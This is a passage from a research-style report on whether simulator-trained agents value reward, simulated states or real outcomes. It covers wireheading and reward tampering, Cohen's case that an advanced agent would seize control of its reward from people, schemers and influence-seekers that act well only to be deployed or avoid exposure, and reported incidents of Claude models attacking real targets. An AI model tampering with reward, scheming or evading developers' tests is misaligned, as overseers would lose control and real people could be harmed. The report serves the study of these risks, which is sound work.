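# Whether agents trained in simulators come to value simulated or real outcomes

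## What training in a simulator is, and what a trained goal could be about

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. Trial and error on real machines is slow and breaks things, so engineers often run it in a simulator, a program that computes how an artificial world responds to the agent's actions. Robots learn to walk and grasp this way, and developers of language models now train agents on simulated computer terminals and search engines. Many of these agents later act in the real world.

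Every reward that an agent receives in a simulator comes from a simulated event. The referent of a goal or concept is the thing it is about. If the agent has acquired a goal, that goal's referent might be the score itself, the states of the simulator, things of a kind found both inside and outside the simulator, or only real things. An agent with any of these four goals can earn full reward in training, though one whose goal is only about real things can do so only under special conditions. The differences between these goals may not show until after training.

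### The training loop

Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, trained a robot arm in simulation to lift a cube, push a T-shaped block onto a mark and fit a peg into a hole. As in any such training, the simulator keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers for the position and speed of every object and joint. It uses that state to draw the picture that a camera on the robot's wrist would take. The picture and the joint readings make up the observation. The policy, the trained rule that turns an agent's observations into actions, uses the observation to set target positions for the joints. The simulator then applies its equations of motion to update the state, a formula gives the reward signal for that step, and the cycle repeats.

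In this experiment 1,024 copies of the simulated scene ran side by side for 32 steps at a time. After each batch the algorithm changed the policy's parameters, written θ, so as to raise the expected sum of rewards

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each state. When an action brings more than the estimate, the update makes that action more probable in similar circumstances; when it brings less, less probable. The critic sees the hidden state. The policy never does.

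The policy also does not see the reward, which is used during training to update its parameters. After training, Marangola and colleagues ran the policy on a real arm with no reward and no further updates. It lifted the cube in all 20 trials, placed the T-shaped block in 76.7% of trials (99.3% in simulation), and placed the peg in 66.7% (82.3% in simulation). Computing the same rewards on a real robot would have been hard because, as *Simulation Distillation* (2026) points out, a robot has access only to its raw observations, not to the underlying state of the world.

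For language-model agents, the simulator may itself be a language model. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a world model, a model that learns to predict how an environment will respond to actions. Given a command, it writes what a terminal would print. The team calls training against this model "Sim RL" and training against a live terminal or search engine "Real RL". Such a simulator can be useful without being right about the world. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent learning to look up the weather. The accuracy of the simulated weather report for Seattle matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and answers consistently with what comes back. An agent that cared about the weather in Seattle and an agent that cared only about agreeing with the returned text would both do well.

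### Crates on a pallet

The rest of this report uses one example. Engineers train a robot's policy in a simulated warehouse, where it gets one point for each crate that comes to rest on a pallet and stays there. They then install the policy in a robot that handles real crates in a real warehouse.

The example is close to existing practice. In *Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to choose which box to stack next and where. Its reward for each box was the box's volume divided by the volume the pallet could hold if the simulated stack stayed stable, and zero otherwise. To save time, they left out the robot's movements and had the simulator set each box down at the chosen position. A policy retrained in simulation for the laboratory's equipment later directed a real arm that stacked nine boxes without a collapse.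 In a test for *RoboBPP* (2025) in an office-supplies manufacturer's warehouse, boxes that were stable in the simulator were also stable when a real arm placed them.

What might the crate robot's goal be, supposing it has one? There are four candidates.

- A **reward goal** has as its referent the reward signal or the process that assigns it. The robot's goal is that the number go up.
- A **simulator goal** has as its referent a state of the simulator, here its record that a crate is on a pallet.
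- A **shared-kind goal** is about crates on pallets, whether simulated or real.
- A **real-only goal** is about crates on pallets outside any simulator. Simulated copies do not count.

The table gives what each goal would count as success in three situations, only one of which came up in training.

| Goal | Simulated crate stacked, point awarded (training) | Real crate stacked, no point awarded | Point awarded, no crate stacked |
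|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simulator | Yes | No | No |
| Shared-kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real-only | No | Yes | No |

If the robot stacks twelve crates in a training run, the reward totals twelve, the simulator's record lists twelve crates on pallets, and twelve crates, counting both simulated and real ones, are where they should be. As long as stacking is the only way to change any of these totals, a policy that maximizes one also maximizes the others, so the training update does not favor any one of them as the policy's goal.

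*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the same point with an example about apricots. A person rewards an agent by pressing a button when they see an apricot on a plate. As long as putting an apricot there is the only effective way to get the button pressed, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to put apricots on plates. The two differ once the agent can make convincing fake apricots or reach the button.

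The "No" in the training column of the real-only row needs more explanation. A robot with a real-only goal that recognized the simulator, and saw no further use in stacking there, would leave the crates alone. It would earn no reward, and the updates would change it. It could still earn full reward if it mistook the simulated warehouse for a real one, or if it recognized the simulator but expected its behavior in training to affect what happens later. For example, it might expect engineers to retrain a robot that stacks badly, with the result that fewer real crates reach their pallets. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes similar reasoning in policies with goals their designers did not intend. These policies behave well while they predict penalties for behaving badly, and the high reward they earn strengthens the goals that led them to behave well. Such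 reasoning requires an understanding of one's own training, which a box-stacking network does not have but a large language model might.

### The training-compatible goal set

A definition by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, makes the idea of "fitting the training" exact. By a goal they mean a set of internal representations of favored and disfavored outcomes, and for simplicity they treat it as a reward function, that is, an assignment of a number to every possible state. They divide the states into S_train, those the agent visited during training, and S_ood, those it did not. The training-compatible goal set then contains every reward function that meets one condition: in each state in S_train, the action the trained agent takes there has the highest expected reward according to that function. (Their own illustration is a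 video game, CoinRun, whose coin always lay at the end of the level in training, so that "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set.)

In the crate example, S_train contains only states of the simulated warehouse, and every state in which the robot has stacked a real crate belongs to S_ood. Krakovna and Kramar observe that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change the training rewards, so the rearranged function is still in the set. A real crate on a real pallet can therefore be worth one point, as in the shared-kind goal, nothing, as in the simulator goal, or even minus one. The reward goal is also in the set if the description of a state includes the memory cell that stores the score, because in every visited state the value in that cell rose exactly when a crate was stacked.

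The real-only goal fits the definition awkwardly. If nothing done in the simulator ever leads to a real crate, every action in training has zero value under this goal. Stacking then has the highest expected reward only because it ties with every other action, and complete indifference would fit the definition for the same reason. To include the real-only goal properly, the definition would have to extend the states to cover what happens after training, or judge each action by the state the robot believes it is in. It currently does neither, and each of the routes described above depends on one of these changes.

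Which goals can earn maximum reward also depends on how varied the training was. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a model that is trained to collect gold coins but learns to collect round gold things instead. If some training environments contain round gold things that are not coins, the model gets less reward for pursuing that goal. An unintended goal can still earn the maximum if the training data never penalize it, and training in a simulator with no real crates cannot penalize a model for being indifferent to them.

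The set contains the goals that training leaves open, but it doesn't determine which one the agent learns. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent does learn a goal and that training draws it at random from the set. They list both assumptions among the simplifications they would like later work to examine. The first is somewhat doubtful for small robot policies, which may just be well-tuned reactions.

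### Discriminating, believing, preferring

Suppose the crate robot is installed in the real warehouse and stacks every crate. Its goal may extend to real crates, or it may have a goal only about simulated crates and not have noticed the change. In the second case it would be making a mistake, because stacking real crates does not serve its goal. Three questions need separate answers before anyone can infer the robot's goal from its behavior.

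One question is whether the agent can discriminate between simulated and real input, in the sense that something inside it responds to the difference. Marangola and colleagues have some evidence on this. They fitted a statistical model to the activity inside each policy during simulated runs, then used that model to score how typical the activity was when the policy ran on a real robot arm. The real activity was less typical than the simulated activity for their own policy, and even less typical for one trained by imitating a teacher. So the networks contained traces of the difference, but this doesn't show that the policies used them. Engineers often try to prevent such use through domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one setting.

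Belief also requires the agent to take its present surroundings to be simulated, in a way that could guide what it does. What a language model writes while reasoning is poor evidence of this belief, though it is the obvious place to look. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) had six models direct a simulated robot arm in kitchens and laboratories and found that they rarely remarked on the simulation, although the images were not photorealistic. The models may have believed the scene was real, or they may have known it was not and had no reason to mention it.

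*Trilemma* (2026) distinguishes agents that suspect they are being evaluated from agents that only treat the environment as simulated. Agents in the second group do so mostly because they notice that the clock advances with each tool call, and they may never treat the people or the data as invented.

After its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises, Anthropic first reported that the models apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation. In a September 2026 assessment of the incidents, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

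The four candidate goals concern which outcomes the agent prefers once it knows which are simulated and which are real. These preferences can be hard to identify because an agent's actions don't always match its beliefs about what is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by a real person. They replayed the episode with simulated tools, adding evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was real. With enough evidence, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with sixteen pieces of evidence added. Another model in Anthropic's assessment recognized its target as a real company, assumed the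 company was part of the exercise, and went ahead.

Neither case shows that the agent prefers real outcomes to simulated ones. An agent trying to finish its task would act this way whether it believed its surroundings were real or simulated.

### A record in memory is a physical thing

A robot with a simulator goal could still pursue it after moving to a real warehouse, if it understood its situation. The simulator runs on a computer, and its record that a crate is on a pallet is a pattern of electrical states in that computer's memory. The robot could try to reach a machine that runs the simulator, start the program, and set the record. It would care about real crates only as a means to this, if at all. A robot with a reward goal could also keep pursuing it, but that goal is about the number computed from the record. Switching off the scoring while leaving the simulated crates in place would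 therefore interfere only with the reward goal.

Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated crate is a real object. Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, which are roughly data structures that exist because of computations in the hardware. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, replies that this argument, if sound, must also apply to every galaxy in an astronomer's simulation, which he considers an unreasonable multiplication of objects. He prefers to say that the computer supplies a description of a fictional model, and that the galaxy is part of the fiction. The disagreement makes little difference for the robot, because on either view the computer's memory exists and someone can change what it holds.

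It is harder to say which physical states would satisfy the goal. *Universe creation on a computer* notes that many different electronic states of a memory count as the same logical state, and argues that causal processes do not determine what a logical state represents. A copy of the simulator on another machine might satisfy the goal, and so might a file containing the same numbers with no simulator running. Training never gave the robot a reason to treat these differently, so "simulator goal" covers a family of goals that are all compatible with the same rewards.

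### What is at stake

A firm that trains warehouse robots in simulation is relying on them to have a shared-kind or real-only goal. A robot with either of the other goals may stack crates well until it can tell simulation from reality and has another way to achieve its goal, so the firm can't tell from its good performance before then that it has the wrong goal.

People who test agents in simulators also can't easily tell how the agents would act if the outcomes were real. In Alt's benchmark, a program checks whether the robot has poured bleach into acid by reading tags that identify the simulated liquids, and no gas is released. A model that pours the bleach may be careless about people's safety, or it may recognize that nobody is there to be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a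 simulation, partly because some models describe real deployments as simulated too. Good behavior is also hard to interpret, because a model may act safely when it suspects a test. In Alt's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes.

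## The view that agents come to value reward, and the case against it

A robot rewarded for stacking crates can miss out on reward when a crate slips. If it could set the reward signal directly, it could get the maximum reward at every step. Researchers call this wireheading, which means gaining reward by interfering with its measurement or delivery, without achieving what the designers wanted to measure. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example from 1954, in which rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their own brains soon forgot to eat and sleep.

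The strongest argument for expecting agents to value reward comes from the theory of wireheading. It shows that an agent skilled enough at getting reward often does best by pursuing the reward signal itself.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their delusion box is any device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The world's output passes through that program, and the agent observes the result.

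The agents in this theory are idealized. Each one considers every computable world that fits its observations, weights those worlds by their prior probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run such an agent, but the idealization shows how an agent would pursue a given goal if it weren't limited by skill. Ring and Orseau compared four such agents.

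| Agent | What it tries to achieve | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High observed reward | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, as early as possible | Yes, to produce observations that pass |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Not consistently, since inputs it wrote itself teach it little |

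Suppose the crate robot is the reinforcement-learning agent. Honest stacking brings an expected reward of 0.9 per step because one crate in ten slips, while the box would bring 1 per step. If the robot is sure that the box exists, it expects 1,000 points from 1,000 steps with the box and 900 without it.

If the robot is unsure whether there is a box, let p be the probability it assigns to there being one. Trying to use the box is worth at least p, since the attempt yields 1 if the box is there. Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work earns the full 1 in any world without a box, so honest work is worth at most 0.9p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.1p. The box is certainly the better choice once p is greater than 1 − 0.1p, which means p above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the expected honest reward is r̄ instead of 0.9, the threshold is 1/(2 − r̄), so a clumsier robot that earned 0.5 per step would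 switch by the time p reached 0.67.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box even though its goal doesn't involve reward. Its goal is about observations, so a robot of this type that aims for camera images of full pallets can feed itself those images. Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent is interested in the world outside its inputs.

A wireheading agent would not necessarily be passive. Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, they showed that the best behavior for a reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. This is because the box already supplies the reward, and the remaining danger is that something will change the agent's code.

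### How an agent could reach the reward process

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward that a situation deserves from the reward that arrives:

observed reward = d_s(inner reward).

The inner reward is an accurate evaluation of the state of the world, s, such as 1 when a crate is on a pallet. The function d_s describes how that state changes the reward before it reaches the agent. Normally, d_s leaves the reward unchanged. If the robot has altered its sensor to always report 1, d_s turns every inner reward into 1.

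An agent that maximizes observed reward picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r,

where B(s | a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to state s, and B(r | s) is its probability of observing reward r in that state. In the crate example, stacking scores 0.9 and altering the sensor scores 1. Replace the observed reward with a utility function u(s), which values the states themselves, and the agent maximizes Σ B(s | a) u(s) instead. If u counts crates on pallets, altering the sensor now scores zero.

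Everitt and colleagues extend this analysis with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each event to the events it can influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward. They find that an agent could tamper with its reward in two ways, by changing the program that computes the reward or by falsifying the information that program receives.

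One example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two squares on the grid control whether rocks and diamonds count as +1 or −1, and the agent flips a setting by standing on its square. The best policy for a reward-maximizing agent is to set both to +1 and then push everything into the goal area. If a diagram of the setup has no chain of arrows from tampering to reward, this proves that tampering can't increase reward. The presence of a chain doesn't prove that tampering will increase reward, because an arrow shows only that one thing may depend on another.

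A robot in a simulated warehouse usually can't tamper with its reward. The scoring program runs outside the warehouse and reads the simulator's record directly, so there is no camera for the robot to cover. Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment where the reward is computed. A simulator keeps the reward computation out of the agent's environment unless the simulator has a fault. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a fault that lets players make the console run code of their choosing by performing a particular sequence of moves.

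### Near and distant causes of reward

An agent that maximizes reward has to learn where reward comes from, and its experience may fit more than one answer. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) base an argument on this ambiguity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

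The agent could explain its past rewards by a distant cause, the number on the box, or by a near one, the number the camera sees, because the two have always been equal. It can test which one determines the reward by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. From then on, the way to maximize reward is to control what the camera sees and keep anyone from interfering for as long as possible.

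Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lists and defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent forms hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a person does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
- It has no strong bias toward the distant explanation before it sees any evidence.
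- It can test the two explanations against each other cheaply.
- If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win. (The contest here is with people, over who controls the reward.)

Whether a test is worthwhile depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that honest stacking earns 0.9 per step, that a test gives up one step's reward, and that the agent assigns probability p to the near explanation. If that explanation is right, the agent can earn 1 on every later step. With N steps to go, testing gains an expected 0.1p(N − 1) and loses 0.9. The test is worthwhile for N = 1,000 if p is above roughly 0.9%, but it is never worthwhile for N = 10. Cohen therefore regards agents that plan only a short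 way ahead as one route to safety.

The assumption about bias is the weakest one for agents that train in simulators. Cohen concedes that it probably fails for an agent that has only seen chess boards, because "The world is a chess board, and winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess, and a memory cell that tracks who has won. Similarly, if the crate robot has seen only a simulated warehouse, the simplest explanation of its rewards involves crates and pallets, and the robot has no reason to suspect that a scoring program exists.

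Cohen expects few advanced agents to have so little information about the outside world, because developers will build them on models that already contain a great deal of it. For example, a language model in a simulated terminal has been trained on text about computers, test suites and the people who write them, so the near explanation requires little additional information.

Agents also need not plan rationally. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible world model predicts. One such model might be that the agent is acting in a very faithful simulation and that its reward equals the satisfaction of the simulated operators. Under that model, tampering with the reward process would earn little because it would displease them. The pessimistic agent therefore does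 not tamper, whereas an ordinary agent would try it to see what happens.

### Reward as a cause of learning

All these results concern agents that already maximize reward. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" for any agent that optimizes a reward signal, and do not address whether a trained policy would have some other aim. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that primarily value reward. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one of them.

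Turner's argument starts from the fact that reward changes the policy during training. When the crate robot stacks a crate and receives a point, the update strengthens its tendency to find a crate, grip it and set it down on a pallet. The update can't strengthen thoughts about reward if the network contains none.

Turner argues that even if an early policy happens to connect its actions with reward, this is not a reason to expect the agent to end up valuing reward. A robot working in a blue room might equally well connect its actions with blue walls, and nobody expects it to end up valuing those.

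A more serious objection is that training selects policies for high reward, and so should favor those that aim at reward. Turner replies that if reward comes only when the robot completes the task, selection for reward is equally selection for completing the task. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their overriding aim. Mathematical proofs also show that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions such as thorough exploration. A real robot could not meet that condition, because trying every action would soon destroy it.

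Turner argues that if a robot that already values stacking crates on pallets later discovers a button that gives it reward, it would have a reason to avoid the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and the robot would then stack fewer crates. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result for agents that judge imagined futures by their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by replacing that function with one that is easier to satisfy, although some versions will try to protect the function from any change, including corrections by the designers.

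The case against this view is strong for a small robot policy, because the policy does not receive its reward as an input and starts from random parameters, with no concept of being scored.

### Agents that plan for predicted reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns. Other methods give the agent a world model that also predicts reward, and the agent does aim at reward because it chooses the course of action with the highest predicted reward.

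However, it maximizes a prediction. Suppose a planning robot has learned in the simulator to predict one point whenever a crate settles on a pallet. In a real warehouse, the same predictor may predict one point for a real crate, although nobody awards it, and the robot will stack the crate. The predictor may assign no value to a plan to seize the scoring computer, because nothing like that happened in training. This robot would behave as if it had a shared-kind goal. To behave as if it had a reward goal, it would need a predictor that represents the scoring process, which raises Cohen's question about near and distant causes again.

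Policy-gradient training can also produce a policy that learns from reward while it runs. For example, a network might have to choose between two levers, of which only the left gives reward. If the network has no memory, it learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after engineers stop the training and swap the levers. If it instead receives its recent rewards as an input, and the levers are swapped often during training, it learns to change levers after a few failures. It can then do this without any further change to its parameters.

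Cohen uses a similar example against Turner. An agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out early what brings reward in each game and then do that. Cohen concludes that an agent that does well across many environments must be able to aim at reward deliberately, and that it would find this strategy effective elsewhere too. Critics reply that people approach a new game with expectations about what counts as success, and then revise them. Cohen considers this the same as aiming at reward, as long as reward is the measure of success.

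That condition matters because wireheading begins when reward stops measuring success. The network with the levers uses reward as evidence about which lever to pull, but this doesn't show whether it would tamper with the reward if it could.

Turner also points out that most people don't arrange their lives around stimulating their brain's reward system, although they probably learn many of their values by reinforcement. Cohen replies that people have inborn drives, such as an attraction to others before any romantic contact. If reinforcement did not create those drives, people are poor evidence of what reinforcement learning alone would produce.

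### What Turner withdrew

Turner has since withdrawn one of the arguments from 2022. It held that reward could become an agent's main goal only if reward-directed thinking appeared early in reinforcement learning, and that an agent knows nothing about reward at that stage. The crate robot does start out knowing nothing about reward, but a language model has already learned the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins. It may also have read many descriptions of AI systems that pursue reward. If it thinks about how to get a high score from its grader, the program or model that scores its output, and then scores well, the update can make such thinking more common.

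Since 2022, Turner has come to think it more likely that a model will pursue reward directly. One reason is that the training text contains a stereotype that clever AIs always want reward, and a model may come to apply that stereotype to itself. Another is that developers could probably make a model prioritize reward simply by telling it or training it to.

Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and predicts that standard training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. Models have rarely tampered with their reward in tests so far, which fits that prediction. Turner also warns against treating specification gaming as evidence that a model values reward. For example, a coding model might write the expected answers into its program to pass the tests. This satisfies the literal task in a way its designers did not intend, but leaves the reward process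 untouched. The model could do this because it wants reward, or because it has learned that its job is to pass tests.

### Which motivations training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) brings these views into one framework. It treats an AI's behavior as the result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. To predict an AI's motivations, one considers how well each possible motivation would bring about its own selection, and then how likely it was to arise.

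They use a causal graph to answer the question about selection. For the crate robot, the graph would run from the robot's movements to the simulator's record of crates on pallets, then to the reward, the policy that engineers install, and finally real crates. The simulator goal and the reward goal concern steps before selection, a real-only goal concerns what happens afterward, and a shared-kind goal covers both simulated and real crates.

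Mallen and Shlegeris call AIs "fitness-seekers" if they pursue their own selection, or something that closely causes it, for its own sake. One kind is the reward-seeker, which acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. Another is the influence-seeker, which tries to ensure that its current motivations keep shaping the AI's behavior. The two respond differently when developers test them by credibly offering high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker refuses so that it won't be exposed.

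"Schemers" are a separate category of AIs, which seek selection as a means to something that follows from it. By this definition, a robot whose goal concerns only real outcomes is a schemer if it stacks simulated crates so that engineers will install it, even if its goal is harmless. An AI could also have a collection of narrow motivations that together earn full reward without any of them being about reward.

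All three kinds can score equally well in training, and sometimes exactly what an agent wants makes no difference to whether training selects for it. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that wants a high number in the log files where developers store rewards. If the AI's best way to get that number is to do the task well, training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the log without changing the reward that the algorithm uses, the edit does not strengthen the motivation.

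The outcome therefore depends partly on which motivations a network learns most easily, and the considerations conflict. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters than a patchwork of narrow habits, but the habits are quicker to compute. There are far more possible long-term goals than kinds of fitness-seeking, which favors schemers. But a schemer that only needs to earn reward during training might lose the unused part of its reasoning and become a reward-seeker.

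The variety of training may matter more than any of these. When an AI enters an unfamiliar environment, it has no habits that fit, but it may be able to work out what would score well. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that training then strengthens the general motivation to score well. In a toy model of how large this effect could be, an agent trains in K environments, each with one action that earns reward. A general pattern, "do what the grader here rewards", pushes the agent toward the rewarded action in every environment with strength g. A narrow pattern for environment i pushes the agent toward the rewarded action only in that environment, with strength sᵢ.

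The probability of the right action depends on the sum g + sᵢ, so each update in environment i raises g and sᵢ by the same amount. If every strength starts at zero, g always equals the total of the narrow strengths. After equal practice in each of K environments, the general pattern contributes K/(K + 1) of the sum g + sᵢ, which is half for an agent trained in one environment and 99% for an agent trained in ninety-nine. In a new environment, only the general pattern affects the action.

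The same arithmetic favors any pattern that works everywhere. "Do what the instructions ask" would grow just as fast if graders always rewarded it. Turner made this point in the 2022 essay, arguing that a broad range of tasks may reinforce thinking about reward but selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. When a faulty grader rewards something other than what the instructions ask, however, following instructions loses reward and a pattern directed at the grader gains it. Neither pattern can grow unless the network can represent instructions or graders, so the argument barely applies to the crate robot, which has one warehouse and no such concepts.

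### When the scoring stops

Engineers usually leave out the scoring program when they move the robot's policy to a real warehouse. If the robot's goal is reward but it mistakes the real warehouse for the simulated one, it will keep stacking because it expects points, even though it will not receive any.

A robot that is unsure whether anyone is scoring the run can still have a reason to stack crates. If q is its probability that someone is, stacking one crate is worth 0.9q and standing idle is worth nothing, so even a small q is enough if those are the only options. Suppose the robot could also try to reach a machine that runs the scoring program and award itself a point. At q = 1%, stacking is worth 0.009, so the attempt is better if its chance of success is above 0.9%. That threshold falls as the robot becomes more certain that nobody is scoring the run.

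Once the agent is certain, its goal gives it no reason to stack, and any stacking it does comes from habit. What it does instead depends on its exact goal. If it cares only about the reward for the current run, and no scoring program is within reach, every action is worth the same to it. If it wants the reward signal to be high whenever and wherever there is one, it has a reason to restart the scoring program and control it.

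Mallen and Shlegeris think fitness-seekers are somewhat likely to keep following whatever selection pressures they meet after training, which makes them in one sense easier to control than schemers. The warehouse firm could tell a reward-seeking robot that the firm will score recordings of its real work and use the scores in further training. The robot would then have a reason to stack real crates well, but only while that seemed a better way to get a high score than interfering with the scoring.

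## The view that goals are about the simulated things the agent was trained on

If Turner is right about how reward works, training gives the crate robot a tendency to stack crates. Every crate that helped form this tendency was simulated. According to one family of philosophical theories, this kind of history determines what a state of mind is about. If these theories are right, the robot probably has a simulator goal.

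### Teleosemantics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why the simplest causal theory of meaning, which holds that a mental state represents whatever causes it, cannot account for error. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her state represents whatever causes it, it represents "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake.

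Teleosemantics uses functions to explain how a mental state can misrepresent something. A damaged heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because natural selection favored hearts for doing so. Similarly, Joan's state can be about cats, and wrong about the fox, if selection or learning favored it for tracking cats. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts learning with feedback among the sources of such functions, which makes the theory relevant to a trained robot.

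The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out a version based on learning. He says that a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. Indication can't be false, so Dretske adds that R represents C when R has the function of indicating C, which it may fail to do. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at some pellets while exploring, likes the taste, and forms a connection between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state goes with red pellets, so according to Dretske the state comes to represent them.

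The crate robot's training follows similar steps:

1. Early in training, some pattern of activity in the network, call it K, tends to occur when the simulator's record places a crate in front of the camera.
2. The robot sometimes closes its gripper when K occurs. If the record places a crate there, the crate may reach a pallet and earn a point. If a brown patch on the floor caused K, the gripper closes on nothing and the robot earns no point.
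3. Because K usually goes with crates in the record, the updates strengthen the connection between K and gripping.
4. K now has the function of indicating crates in the record.

In the real warehouse, K occurs in front of a real crate, but no simulator is running and no record lists a crate. If K represents simulated crates, it is now wrong, just as Joan was wrong about the fox.

K is like a belief, but explaining a goal requires an account of desire. David Papineau, another teleosemanticist, holds that a desire is about the effect that led selection or learning to favor it. A learned desire is therefore about a condition that rewarded the individual in the past. If some state of the robot's network drives it to stack, training preserved that state because it led the robot to put simulated crates on simulated pallets. On this account, the robot would have a simulator goal, and stacking a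 real crate would not satisfy it.

### Whether the robot has goals at all

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them. It learned to label pictures of pandas because certain patterns in its network correlated with pandas, yet it doesn't pursue anything. Its training supplied the correct label for each picture, and its answers never affected which picture came next. A reinforcement learner's actions do affect what it faces next, and its learning algorithm takes this into account. Butlin proposes that only systems that learned in this way are agents with goals.

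Q-learning, a common method, shows how this works. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose that gripping a crate earns nothing, placing it earns one point, γ is 0.9, both estimates start at zero, and each update closes half the gap. After the first success, the estimate for placing rises to 0.5. The next time the robot grips a crate, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for gripping rises to 0.225. The robot comes to grip crates because of what gripping makes possible later.

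Butlin still counts a policy as an agent after engineers freeze it and install it in a real robot, because the right kind of history still explains its actions. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the policy's every move does not count, so two robots could behave identically even though only one has a goal.

Butlin's account supports the claim that the crate robot has a goal, but does not clearly support the claim that it has a simulator goal. On this account, an agent's actions are the ones that learning selected for their contribution to cumulative reward, so reward is the natural standard of success. Butlin also notes that the account does not describe what it is to have a goal in mind while acting. The account leaves open whether the robot's goal is about points or about the simulated crates that earned them.

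### The algorithm and the engineers

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defends a version of teleosemantics that does not depend on biology. In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever it has been optimized to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a territory and not the reverse, although each carries information about the other. The mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the territory. Similarly, K is about the simulator's record because training adjusts K to fit the record and does not change the record to fit K.

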